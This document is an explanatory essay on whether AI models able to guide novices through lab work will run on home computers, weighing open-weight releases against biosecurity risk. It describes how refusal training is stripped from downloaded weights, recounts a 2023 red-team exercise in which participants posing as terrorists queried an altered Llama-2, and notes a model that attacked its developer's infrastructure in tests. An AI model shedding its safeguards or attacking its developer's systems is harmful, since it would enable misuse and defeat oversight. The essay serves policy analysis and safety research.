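# Expert AI laboratory help on a private computer: whether anyone will be able to have it, and when

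## What an AI laboratory expert on a private computer would be

An AI laboratory expert on a private computer would be an AI model that runs on a machine its user owns and guides them through experiments about as well as an experienced scientist standing beside them. Nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Whether and when one will exist depends partly on how good AI models get at practical laboratory work, and partly on how fast that ability spreads from the few leading companies to software anyone can download.

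For example, someone with no scientific training might want to find out what is wrong with the soil on their farm. They have a spare room, a bench, some basic second-hand equipment and a desktop computer with a camera. The model runs on that computer without needing a network connection. It asks what is in the room and plans the next few weeks of work. It follows the person's hands through the camera and points out when they have picked up the wrong tube. When a result looks odd, it tells them whether to repeat the test or change it, and explains why if they ask.

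Pieces of this already work in well-equipped laboratories. LabOS, a system from a Stanford and Princeton team led by Le Cong and Mengdi Wang, streams video from a scientist's smart glasses to AI models. The models compare the scene with the written protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and show the next step or a warning on the display. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Cong said that junior scientists who trained with LabOS for one week matched the experts' results in one protein experiment: "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor." Cong was judging his own system on a single procedure, and the trainees were already scientists. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist outside the project, found the direction promising but asked for common standards for judging such systems.

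### Four kinds of help

Being "good at biology" can mean at least four different abilities in an AI model: answering exam questions, troubleshooting a problem that someone describes, guiding a beginner through lab work, and doing the work through robots. A model can be excellent at one and poor at another, and much of the disagreement about how capable current models are comes from people citing evidence about one ability to settle an argument about another.

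The ability to answer exam questions is the easiest to test, so most of the impressive results come from exams. Leading models now match or beat experts on many tests of biological knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers. But whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts and knows the answer.

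Troubleshooting is closer to real work. A scientist describes a failed experiment, and the model suggests what went wrong. Models score high on this too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. But someone had to notice the relevant details and write them down before the model could reason about them.

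Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 were designed to be less tidy. OpenAI built the 100 routine tasks in BioBasicsBench around raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that everyday bench work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which the clean figures in scientific papers may not capture. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested how well AI agents decide what to do next. They took 20 decision points from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects, gave the agents everything the laboratory knew at that moment, and asked them to commit to the next step. They graded each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the next best agent, Grok 4.7, met 29.6%.

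The pattern of failure in LabBench is more interesting than the scores. The agents interpreted past experiments well and still rarely chose the right next one, yet one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert colleague supplies exactly that sort of hint, and a beginner can't. (Some caution is in order: each agent ran only once on each of 20 tasks, and what a laboratory decided is not always the only sensible thing it could have done.)

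Guiding a beginner through weeks of work requires all of this and more. The beginner doesn't know which details matter, so the model has to ask for them or observe them directly. It has to catch mistakes before they ruin the material, keep track of what happened on earlier days, and judge whether an unexpected result means the idea was wrong or the work was done badly. Much of what it must teach is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by doing or by watching someone else.

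The clearest harmless example comes from microfabrication, the making of tiny devices on silicon wafers. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe APEX, a headset system they built for a cleanroom at Harvard. It uses four AI agents. The first writes the plan and breaks it into steps, the second describes the view from the headset's camera, and the third uses those descriptions to work out which step the wearer has reached. The fourth keeps a running history, answers questions and flags errors.

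The researchers compared novices who wore the headset with novices who had only the manual. When spreading a thin film evenly over a wafer, the novices with APEX got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt. Those with the manual either produced no continuous film or missed the target by a wide margin. In a plasma etching task, the headset group worked as productively as a typical experienced user, while the manual group often failed to finish the sequence. The team also tested APEX on four kinds of operator error, such as opening the chamber too early, and it detected and corrected them with an average accuracy of 96%.

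This is good evidence that a model can guide hands-on lab work, but weaker evidence that it could do so for someone working at home. APEX relied on recordings of experts doing the same procedures, which the team had matched to each step in advance. A person at home with an unusual project would have no such recordings. The tasks were also single procedures, not projects lasting weeks. The evidence for text chat without a headset is less favorable. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed beginners' conversations with mid-2025 models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, though 2026 models did better on the same questions.

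Trained scientists also want this kind of help, which suggests that watching everything at a bench is hard even for them. One scientist quoted in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of what AI could do for people doing physical research tasks, wanted a camera-based assistant to track what they would normally watch but can't while something else is going wrong. Another designed a system to detect an incubator door left open in an empty equipment room and sound an alert where the scientist was working.

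Robots would replace human hands in the laboratory altogether. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, described laboratories where machines run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that in October 2026 a Google team connected AI agents to laboratory robots and found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. This may be the most powerful kind of help, but it needs a robotic laboratory. Lin and colleagues chose a human wearer because current robots can't manage long, dexterous and safety-critical work such as cleanroom fabrication. For someone with a spare room, the relevant case for now is a model that guides human hands.

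### The expert threshold

A useful expert threshold is therefore based on guidance. A model reaches it when its help lets a novice do laboratory work that would otherwise need a trained specialist beside them.

Defined this way, the threshold concerns what the novice produces at the bench. A model that scores 100% on a biology exam hasn't reached it if beginners who follow its advice still end up with nothing. The novice doesn't have to learn much. Someone who makes a good film by following step-by-step instructions through a headset counts, even though they haven't acquired an expert's skill and may fail the next day without the headset. The threshold also depends on the task. A model could reach it for simple, forgiving procedures years before delicate ones, so any single date for "expert help" is a simplification. The threshold covers only advice, not money, materials, equipment or patience.

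A related term, uplift, means how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. A model can provide substantial uplift and still fall well short of the expert threshold, for example if beginners succeed twice as often with it as without it but still fail nine times in ten.

AI companies' own thresholds are easy to confuse with this one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability at which they add protections, and in 2025 each released a model with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. These steps were precautionary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic, for instance, had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant level, but could not rule it out. A company's decision to add safeguards therefore shows only that it was unsure, not that beginners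 with the model could do a specialist's work.

### Who holds the weights

Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to its input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs about as much as copying any other large file. Anyone with the weights and a big enough computer can run the model.

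The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests and get answers over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that this usually overstates how open they are, since many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or the full code. The difference hardly matters for private use, because nobody needs the training data to run the model.

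A closed service gives its developer several chances to stop misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers screen the model's inputs and outputs, and can block an answer the model would have given. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, close the account, and restrict the most sensitive tools to organizations it has vetted. Researchers keep finding ways around these safeguards, but when they do, the developer can fix the fault for every user at once.

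A local model runs on hardware its user controls. Requests never reach the developer, so it can't monitor them or block the user by closing an account, and it can't switch the model off. If the developer later finds that the model is dangerous, it can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". Websites that host models can take a file down, which is a significant barrier for casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. Licence terms are also hard to enforce; Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work that the licence explicitly forbade. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security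 Institute, notes that users can often remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.

"Open-weight" and "local" mean different things, though. Many people run open-weight models on rented servers, whose owner could in principle notice what they are doing or cut them off. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could also run it in private, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

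Any forecast about home use therefore has to account for two delays. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it, currently a matter of months. The home lag is the time between that same closed model and the first model with the same ability that fits on one consumer machine. The home lag includes the open-weight lag, so adding the two would count the same months twice.

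People with nothing to hide also want models to run locally. APEX sends its video to models in the cloud, which Lin and colleagues list as a weakness because it slows the system and makes the data less secure. They would like to put the models on the headset.

### Why it matters in both directions

Laboratory expertise is scarce and slow to pass on. Learning microfabrication takes months to years of mentorship, according to Lin and colleagues, and a laboratory in a poor country or a school with one science teacher often has nobody to ask. An AI expert that costs nothing beyond the computer would give them that help, and open weights let people adapt it to a local language or problem without the developer's permission. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly argued in 2024 that open models bring less well-resourced people into AI research and development and let users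 keep their data to themselves. A clinic with patient records may be able to use AI only if it can keep those records to itself.

There are early signs of demand. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that Biomni, an open-source AI agent from Stanford that analyses biomedical data and designs experiments, attracted more than 15,000 scientists in its first nine months. Biomni runs in the cloud, and its creators say it still struggles with novel experimental reasoning. The LabOS team has also built a version for medicine, MedOS. By the team's account in The Robot Report, it helped nurses and medical students perform at the level of physicians. If that holds up outside the team's own tests, patients who rarely see a specialist could benefit most.

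The same guidance also works for someone who wants to hurt people. Making a biological weapon takes skill, and the shortage of skilled people who want to do it has been a protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI systems could weaken that protection by pulling together scattered information and tailoring it to the user's situation. The provider of a closed service can at least try to help the medical student and refuse the poisoner, even if it sometimes mistakes one for the other. Nobody can try this with a local model, and its privacy protects the poisoner as well as the clinic's patients.

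Experts disagree about how much this adds to the danger. Some think AI mostly makes people who already have training faster, and others think it will make untrained people capable. The forecast that every private computer will have an expert on it is about untrained people, who have the most to learn and are by far the larger group.

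## The case that everyone will eventually have one

People who expect a laboratory expert on every private computer are usually relying on five premises:

1. Closed models will pass the expert threshold.
2. Open-weight models will follow them past it.
3. The same ability will then fit on cheaper hardware, down to an ordinary home computer.
4. Safeguards on downloaded weights do not hold.
5. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.

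"Everyone will eventually have one" means here that anyone with an ordinary computer could have one if they wanted. If all five premises hold, only the timing is uncertain.

One objection to the first premise is that lab work is a craft. The best reply comes from scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes manual skills, which a beginner can pick up in days or weeks, from the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. If this is right, the person can do the manual work, and the model mainly has to supply the judgment. Models are improving at this. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested gave better advice than those of 2025 and handled badly worded questions much better. However, the agents in the LabBench test rarely chose the right next experiment.

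The second premise requires only one willing developer. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in overall intelligence, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November Moonshot had also released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and are inclined to favor this story, but the ranking comes from Artificial Analysis.

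Giving away such an expensive model can make commercial sense. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot ran so short of computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's servers would allow.

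The third premise could come true if small models improve until one matches today's largest models, or if home computers become powerful enough to run the largest models. An open model can catch up with the frontier without either happening. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of mid-2023, had 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many. The best open models have become harder to run at home even as they have moved closer to the frontier. The premise is that their size delays home use but does not prevent it.

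As for the fourth premise, most of the safety in a downloaded model comes from training it to refuse certain requests. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy workers, describes this training as a thin layer of behavior over knowledge that stays in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can change that behavior. Stephen Casper of MIT, in a talk summarized in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), counted about 7,000 published models that people had deliberately altered to remove safeguards.

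The developer of a closed model can decide which users get a restricted form of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms, with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity in the form for general use. When a model's weights are open, users can choose whether to keep such restrictions. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI planned for this before it released its open model gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers altered the model to make it as dangerous as they could, and found that it still performed worse than the company's closed o3.

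The fifth premise needs little defense. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so a release is hard to reverse. Developers could hold back for years, and a single release would still be enough to make such a model publicly available.

### The 2023 exercise

In October 2023, researchers at MIT and SecureBio published an early version of this argument, along with an experiment on what people could learn from an open model whose safeguards no longer worked. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people around Boston, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists trying to find out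 how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The team chose a virus that it thought very unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

Each participant questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's open model: the standard version and one that outside developers had altered so that it would answer anything. The team had trained the altered version further on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference. The team told participants to be open about their evil intentions in order to imitate a future model with excellent safeguards, since even the safeguards of 2023 could detect a user who announced a plan to kill millions.

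The standard version almost always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed, though one came very close. Several did learn that the project would be feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. The altered model also gave made-up answers, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. In their own tests, the researchers found that it could quickly cover the necessary material for a user who could recognize and ignore its false answers, which a beginner can't do reliably.

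Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would let more people obtain biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They estimated that renting enough computing power to train Llama-2-70B would cost $3 million to $6 million, while producing the altered version cost $200. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe and requiring them to carry insurance.

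Participants in the exercise could search the web, and no group used only the internet, so nobody can tell how much the model added to what they would have found anyway. Comparing the two versions of Llama shows the effect of refusals but doesn't measure uplift. Other evidence from that period had the same weakness. *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of a policy paper that called for a ban on powerful open models, traced much of that paper's evidence on biology to a single experiment without a control group.

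Gopal and colleagues had partly anticipated the complaint. They claimed only that a model makes the information much easier to find and understand, and that this ease affects what people do, not that the information was unavailable elsewhere. One of them later conceded in an online discussion that a search-only group would have made the study more rigorous. The researcher also accepted that the study doesn't show that the open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the claim about future models.

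Jeff Kaufman, a colleague at SecureBio, had already separated the two claims. In *Public Weights?*, Kaufman (2023) thought the paper showed well that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards. Kaufman treated whether current models already helped people cause a pandemic as a separate question, and wanted a follow-up with a group that had no AI to test it. Kaufman guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but the chance of that on a prediction market was only 17%.

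Kaufman argued that even if the models of 2023 added nothing, very good public ones would probably arrive within a few years, and then anyone with a good graphics card could have "their own personal amoral virologist advisor". He thought a world where people can reach AI only through a few cautious, heavily regulated organizations would be a huge loss of potential, but he saw no way to avoid it without safeguards that users couldn't easily remove.

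Three years later, the forecast looks half right. Very good public models did arrive, but the best of them are far too big for one good graphics card. The exercise also supports less of the five-premise argument than its title suggests. It is direct evidence for the fourth premise but provides little evidence about the first, because it involved no laboratory work.

### What a release might cost in lives

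The best-known numerical estimate of the danger comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt (2025) estimated that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year, on average across possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die as a result, and in a very few years millions would.

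The figure is the extra harm from releasing such models openly, compared with a world in which nobody does so and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse. It is not the total harm that AI might do through biology.

Greenblatt starts from COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people, and assumes that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like that by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. That works out to a little over 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000 with pandemics the size of COVID, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 points, or one more pandemic every 300 years. Greenblatt stresses that some pandemics could be much deadlier than COVID and that one widely reported attack could inspire others, and these worst cases presumably account for the rest of the 100,000.

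All of this is very uncertain, as Greenblatt says, and depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people would try. One reader objected that there seem to be hardly any terrorists who try to do the most damage possible. Greenblatt agreed there are few, but replied that probabilities this low require only a few attempts. The estimate also assumes today's weak defenses. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and guesses that leaving virology data out of a model's training might cut the risk by half or two thirds.

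Greenblatt still thinks that the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the deaths, because open weights reduce a larger danger, which is that AI systems eventually take over. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and thinks open weights lower it by letting researchers outside the companies study strong models freely and by showing the public what AI can do. The ordinary economic benefits are probably not enough to outweigh the deaths. At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that open weights are worth that much to the economy.

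That could outweigh so many deaths because cutting the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save about eight million lives in expectation, as many as the estimated deaths from 80 years of openness. But nobody knows whether open weights cut the chance by that much, or at all. A commenter on Greenblatt's post looked for safety research using the largest open models and found very little. Researchers mostly used small ones. If that is typical, releasing only small models could preserve most of the research benefit, and those models would become dangerous somewhat later. Greenblatt accepted that the benefit was quite uncertain.

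Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases and describes them as "paying a large tax in blood". Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or sustain and copy themselves without human help, and probably also once they can greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

The threshold in this estimate is lower than the expert threshold, because a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background without replacing a specialist in the lab. Open models may already meet it. Anthropic couldn't rule out in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had reached this level, and a year later Kimi K3 ranked above all but two models, though that was a general ranking, not a test of biology. If open models do meet the threshold, a few quiet years would be almost no evidence of whether Greenblatt is right, because quiet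 years are very likely when the extra risk is a fraction of a percent a year.

### Whether "eventually" follows

Some of the five premises are much firmer than others.

| Premise | How firm it is | What would make it fail for good | Who attacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed models pass the threshold | A trend | Advice never makes up for a beginner's lack of experience | Doubters who stress tacit knowledge |
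| 2. Open-weight models follow | A trend that depends on people's choices | Every capable developer stops publishing | People who want or expect a ban |
| 3. The ability fits on home hardware | A trend | Small models and home computers both stop improving too soon | People who think expertise needs very large models |
| 4. Safeguards do not hold | Near-certain for refusals, less so for missing knowledge | Developers find a way to leave out dangerous knowledge that users can't undo | Researchers working on built-in defenses |
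| 5. Nobody can recall weights | Near-certain | Someone finds and deletes every copy | Almost nobody |

Advocates of open access mostly accept the premises but dispute that the outcome would be bad. A social collapse that ended advanced chipmaking would threaten the first three premises.

A ten-year stall in any of the trends would only delay the result, so only a permanent failure would refute the argument that everyone will eventually have one. This makes the argument hard to refute but also rather uninformative, since it is equally compatible with a home expert in 2028 and one in 2090. The conclusion is also less certain than its strongest premises. If each of the three trends has a 90% chance of never failing permanently, each of the other two premises has a 99% chance of being true, and all five are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 71%.

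The better models get at helping beginners, the stronger the pressure on governments to stop open-weight releases. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects expensive hacking or a small AI-assisted attack to cause a panic and then a ban, long before anything on the scale of a plague. He admits that progress might be too fast for a minor attack to come first as a warning. China's government matters most, because Chinese companies make the best open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech in favor of openness also called for security and control, and that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these with openness.

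The fourth premise has a different weakness, because a model can't reveal information it never learned. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed material on biological risks from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then did little better than chance on tests of that knowledge and kept their general abilities, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. Even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, they still scored well below unfiltered models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and no defense the team tried held up against every attack. It is also unclear how well results from such small models apply to large ones.

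Even if filtering worked completely, most of the forecast would stand. A farmer testing soil in a spare room doesn't need a model that knows about pandemic viruses. For harmless work, the argument holds without its fourth premise, and good filtering would make it easier for governments to tolerate open models. It would still be uncertain whether everyone will have an expert that helps with any task, including dangerous ones.

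A ban would be harder to make work, because it would have to cover every country with a capable developer and take effect before anyone publishes a model that has passed the expert threshold. If it came later, the third premise could still come true without another release. People would already have the weights, perhaps for a model too big for any machine they owned, and a ban on new models wouldn't stop them from buying a computer ten years later that could run it.

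## The cases for doubt, for prevention and for open access

Three groups disagree with the forecast or with the alarm about it, for different reasons. Doubters think beginners are held back mainly by a lack of hands-on skill, equipment and colleagues, which no adviser can supply. Supporters of prevention think governments or developers can keep the most dangerous models closed, at least until defenses are ready. Advocates of open access mostly accept the forecast and think the world will be better for it.

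### Doubt

In *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn set two tests for anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons. They must show that a model provides information people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, and that the lack of this information is what now stops people from making these weapons. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium makes more sense than censoring physics textbooks. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove at most that 0.1%.

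These percentages can be misleading, because a long project fails if any necessary part of it fails. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of working out what to do and a separate 10% chance of managing everything else. Their chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises the 1% to 50% makes success fifty times as likely, at 5%, even though everything else is as hard as before. But if they already had a 90% chance of working out what to do, a perfect adviser would raise their chance of success only from 9% to 10%. So the doubters have to show either that the necessary knowledge is already easy to get, or that a model can't supply the kind of knowledge people lack.

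Scholars of past weapons programs argue that a model can't supply expert laboratory help. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes an anthrax weapon that the Soviet Union designed at an institute in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from Russia came to work alongside them. Even then, they needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to their own equipment, skills and local conditions, and the result differed from the original design.

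Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people who expect AI to overcome this barrier define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that nobody has written down yet. Some of what a skilled person does is unconscious, so they couldn't explain it if asked. Some knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, because no single member had all of it. Some lies in how an organization arranges its work. Secret programs are especially bad at building such knowledge, because hiding from the authorities makes it harder for people to learn from each other. Her earlier paper, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), used the American and Soviet programs to argue that gathering the right information and expertise doesn't guarantee success.

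The Soviet case is strong evidence against relying on written instructions. It is weaker evidence against a model that meets the expert threshold, because the visiting team worked beside the staff and helped them with what the documents left out, which is roughly what such a model would do. The three further years are harder to dismiss, since the plant had already received the experts' help. But this was industrial production, and someone running one simple test in a spare room has much less to adapt.

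She also argues that beginners can't tell good AI advice from bad. The conversations that Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed support this for the models of mid-2025. But if the advice becomes reliable, beginners will have less need to judge it, and her case will depend more on the skills that words can't convey.

People disagree about how much of lab work those skills make up. Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from hands-on mentors. But a researcher who worked on the 2023 exercise with Llama 2 recalled that, as a newcomer to a synthetic biology lab, they had mostly asked senior students how to check whether a step had worked, not how to hold the instruments. The researcher thought a model could now answer many of those questions.

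Arnold and Mauroni (2026), doubters with long experience in arms control and in chemical and biological defense, accept in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that worries about AI-enabled attacks may be valid. But they object that speculation about such attacks pushes aside work on weapons that states already have, including the chemical weapons Russia uses in Ukraine. They want policy to start from data on actual incidents, and point out that in 2024 the US government stopped funding one of the few databases of attempts by non-state groups. That is a good reason to fund the database, but past attempts were made without AI, so records of them can't reveal much about what people could do with its help.

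Kathleen Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, likewise accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but writes that "that possibility remains distant". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, found no scientific support at the time for the popular fears, and called for research on every stage between a chatbot's answer and actual harm. Official reviews had become somewhat more concerned by October 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update still called the evidence limited and contested, but warned that specialized lab skills could become more widespread as AI tools automate parts of the work.

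The weakest doubt is that AI isn't useful for this kind of work at all. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one self-described supporter of open source called this "ultimately a losing argument", since AI was getting better at helping with almost everything. The researcher from the Llama 2 exercise asked doubters whether they would bet on language models having roughly no effect on drug research over the following three to ten years, which would look like a bad bet now. But an AI that speeds up trained scientists doesn't necessarily enable untrained people to do the same work, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* treats the question of whom the tools help most as decisive for the risk.

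### Prevention

Very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model, so governments could keep the most capable models closed by persuading or compelling a handful of companies. That is far easier than policing millions of home computers. The companies may also decide to keep these models closed without government pressure. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that large companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to keep releasing weights once models became so capable that releasing them would do more harm than good.

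There were signs of this in America by then. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for basing its approval of gpt-oss partly on the model being weaker than the company's closed ones. Meta, which had long promoted open models, delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls, citing "novel safety concerns".

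The objection that Chinese companies would release open models anyway has weakened since August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as an online service but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety tests with security partners. In December, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported that MiniMax had gone further with its new model M4. The company restricted some of the model's abilities in the public release and will offer them only to a limited set of research institutions in China. DeepSeek, whose open models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

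Ma writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with a reason to present these companies as responsible. But MiniMax also had a selfish reason to be careful, even without government pressure, because it could be among the first targets. In its tests, M4 managed to attack the company's own infrastructure, which led MiniMax to strengthen its defenses.

These companies only delayed or trimmed their releases, which is far from keeping dangerous models closed for good, and the dangers they described were mostly about hacking. Self-restraint also depends on noticing the danger in time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained its model to find software flaws and unintentionally made it much better at exploiting them too. The model's score on ExploitBench, one test of this ability, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A developer could similarly produce a model with expert laboratory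 skills while training it for something else.

Governments have reasons to want open models too. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China spreads open-weight models deliberately, to make other countries depend on them. Its first recommendation was to build an American alternative. If both countries want the world to use their open models, each has less reason to stop releasing them. China might still tighten its rules, and Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a change could be close. But Webster has noted that China's existing AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

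Many people who want limits oppose a general ban. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be worldwide to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten it too.

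Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with each step toward openness depending on credible evidence that the developer can keep the risks under control. They worry that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something just as capable. They also reject the argument that open models are safe because no disaster has happened so far, since people might learn that a model was dangerous only after its release. Arnold and Mauroni would put the burden of proof on those who warn of the threat, and ask for real-world evidence before money and attention move to a hypothetical danger. Much of the disagreement over prevention is about who should have to prove their case while the evidence is poor.

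A delay could be worthwhile even if the weights eventually come out. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one biosecurity advocate listed some missing defenses, including checks on customers who order biological services, monitoring for new outbreaks and much better protective equipment. With those in place, he didn't expect an open model to make the world appreciably less safe. He wanted a delay far longer than the 90 days software companies often get to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it.

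UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Amodei says that defending against a pandemic virus would take several years at best. If open models trail by a similar amount in biology, rules would have to delay them for years beyond that to leave enough time to prepare a defense.

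Some supporters of openness would accept a temporary limit but don't believe it would stay temporary. In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn wrote that rules would be much less worrying if they loosened as tests showed larger models to be safe. But regulators avoid risk and regulations usually grow, and some campaigners already wanted tighter limits than the government did. An automatic expiry date might partly address this concern, though a government that still saw a danger could renew the rule.

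### Open access

In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against restrictions on open models. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft organized it and 235 companies signed, eventually including OpenAI. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that open models make AI cheaper and let hospitals, farms and universities adapt it to their needs. They also think closed models are risky, because if everyone depends on a few providers, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders may not be able to see when something has gone wrong.

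The concern about power goes beyond reliability. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. The AI Frontiers article calls such a future "digital feudalism". Konwinski doesn't want openness regardless of the risks, and proposes a shared research program with enough resources to compete with the companies. This would address some of the worry about concentration without giving everyone a model to run at home, but people outside the program would still depend on somebody's permission.

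If only three companies offered expert AI laboratory help, they could decide which experiments an independent scientist was allowed to ask about, raise the price, or close the service. A clinic or a school might have no way to appeal. A clinic that ran a model on its own computer would make those decisions itself.

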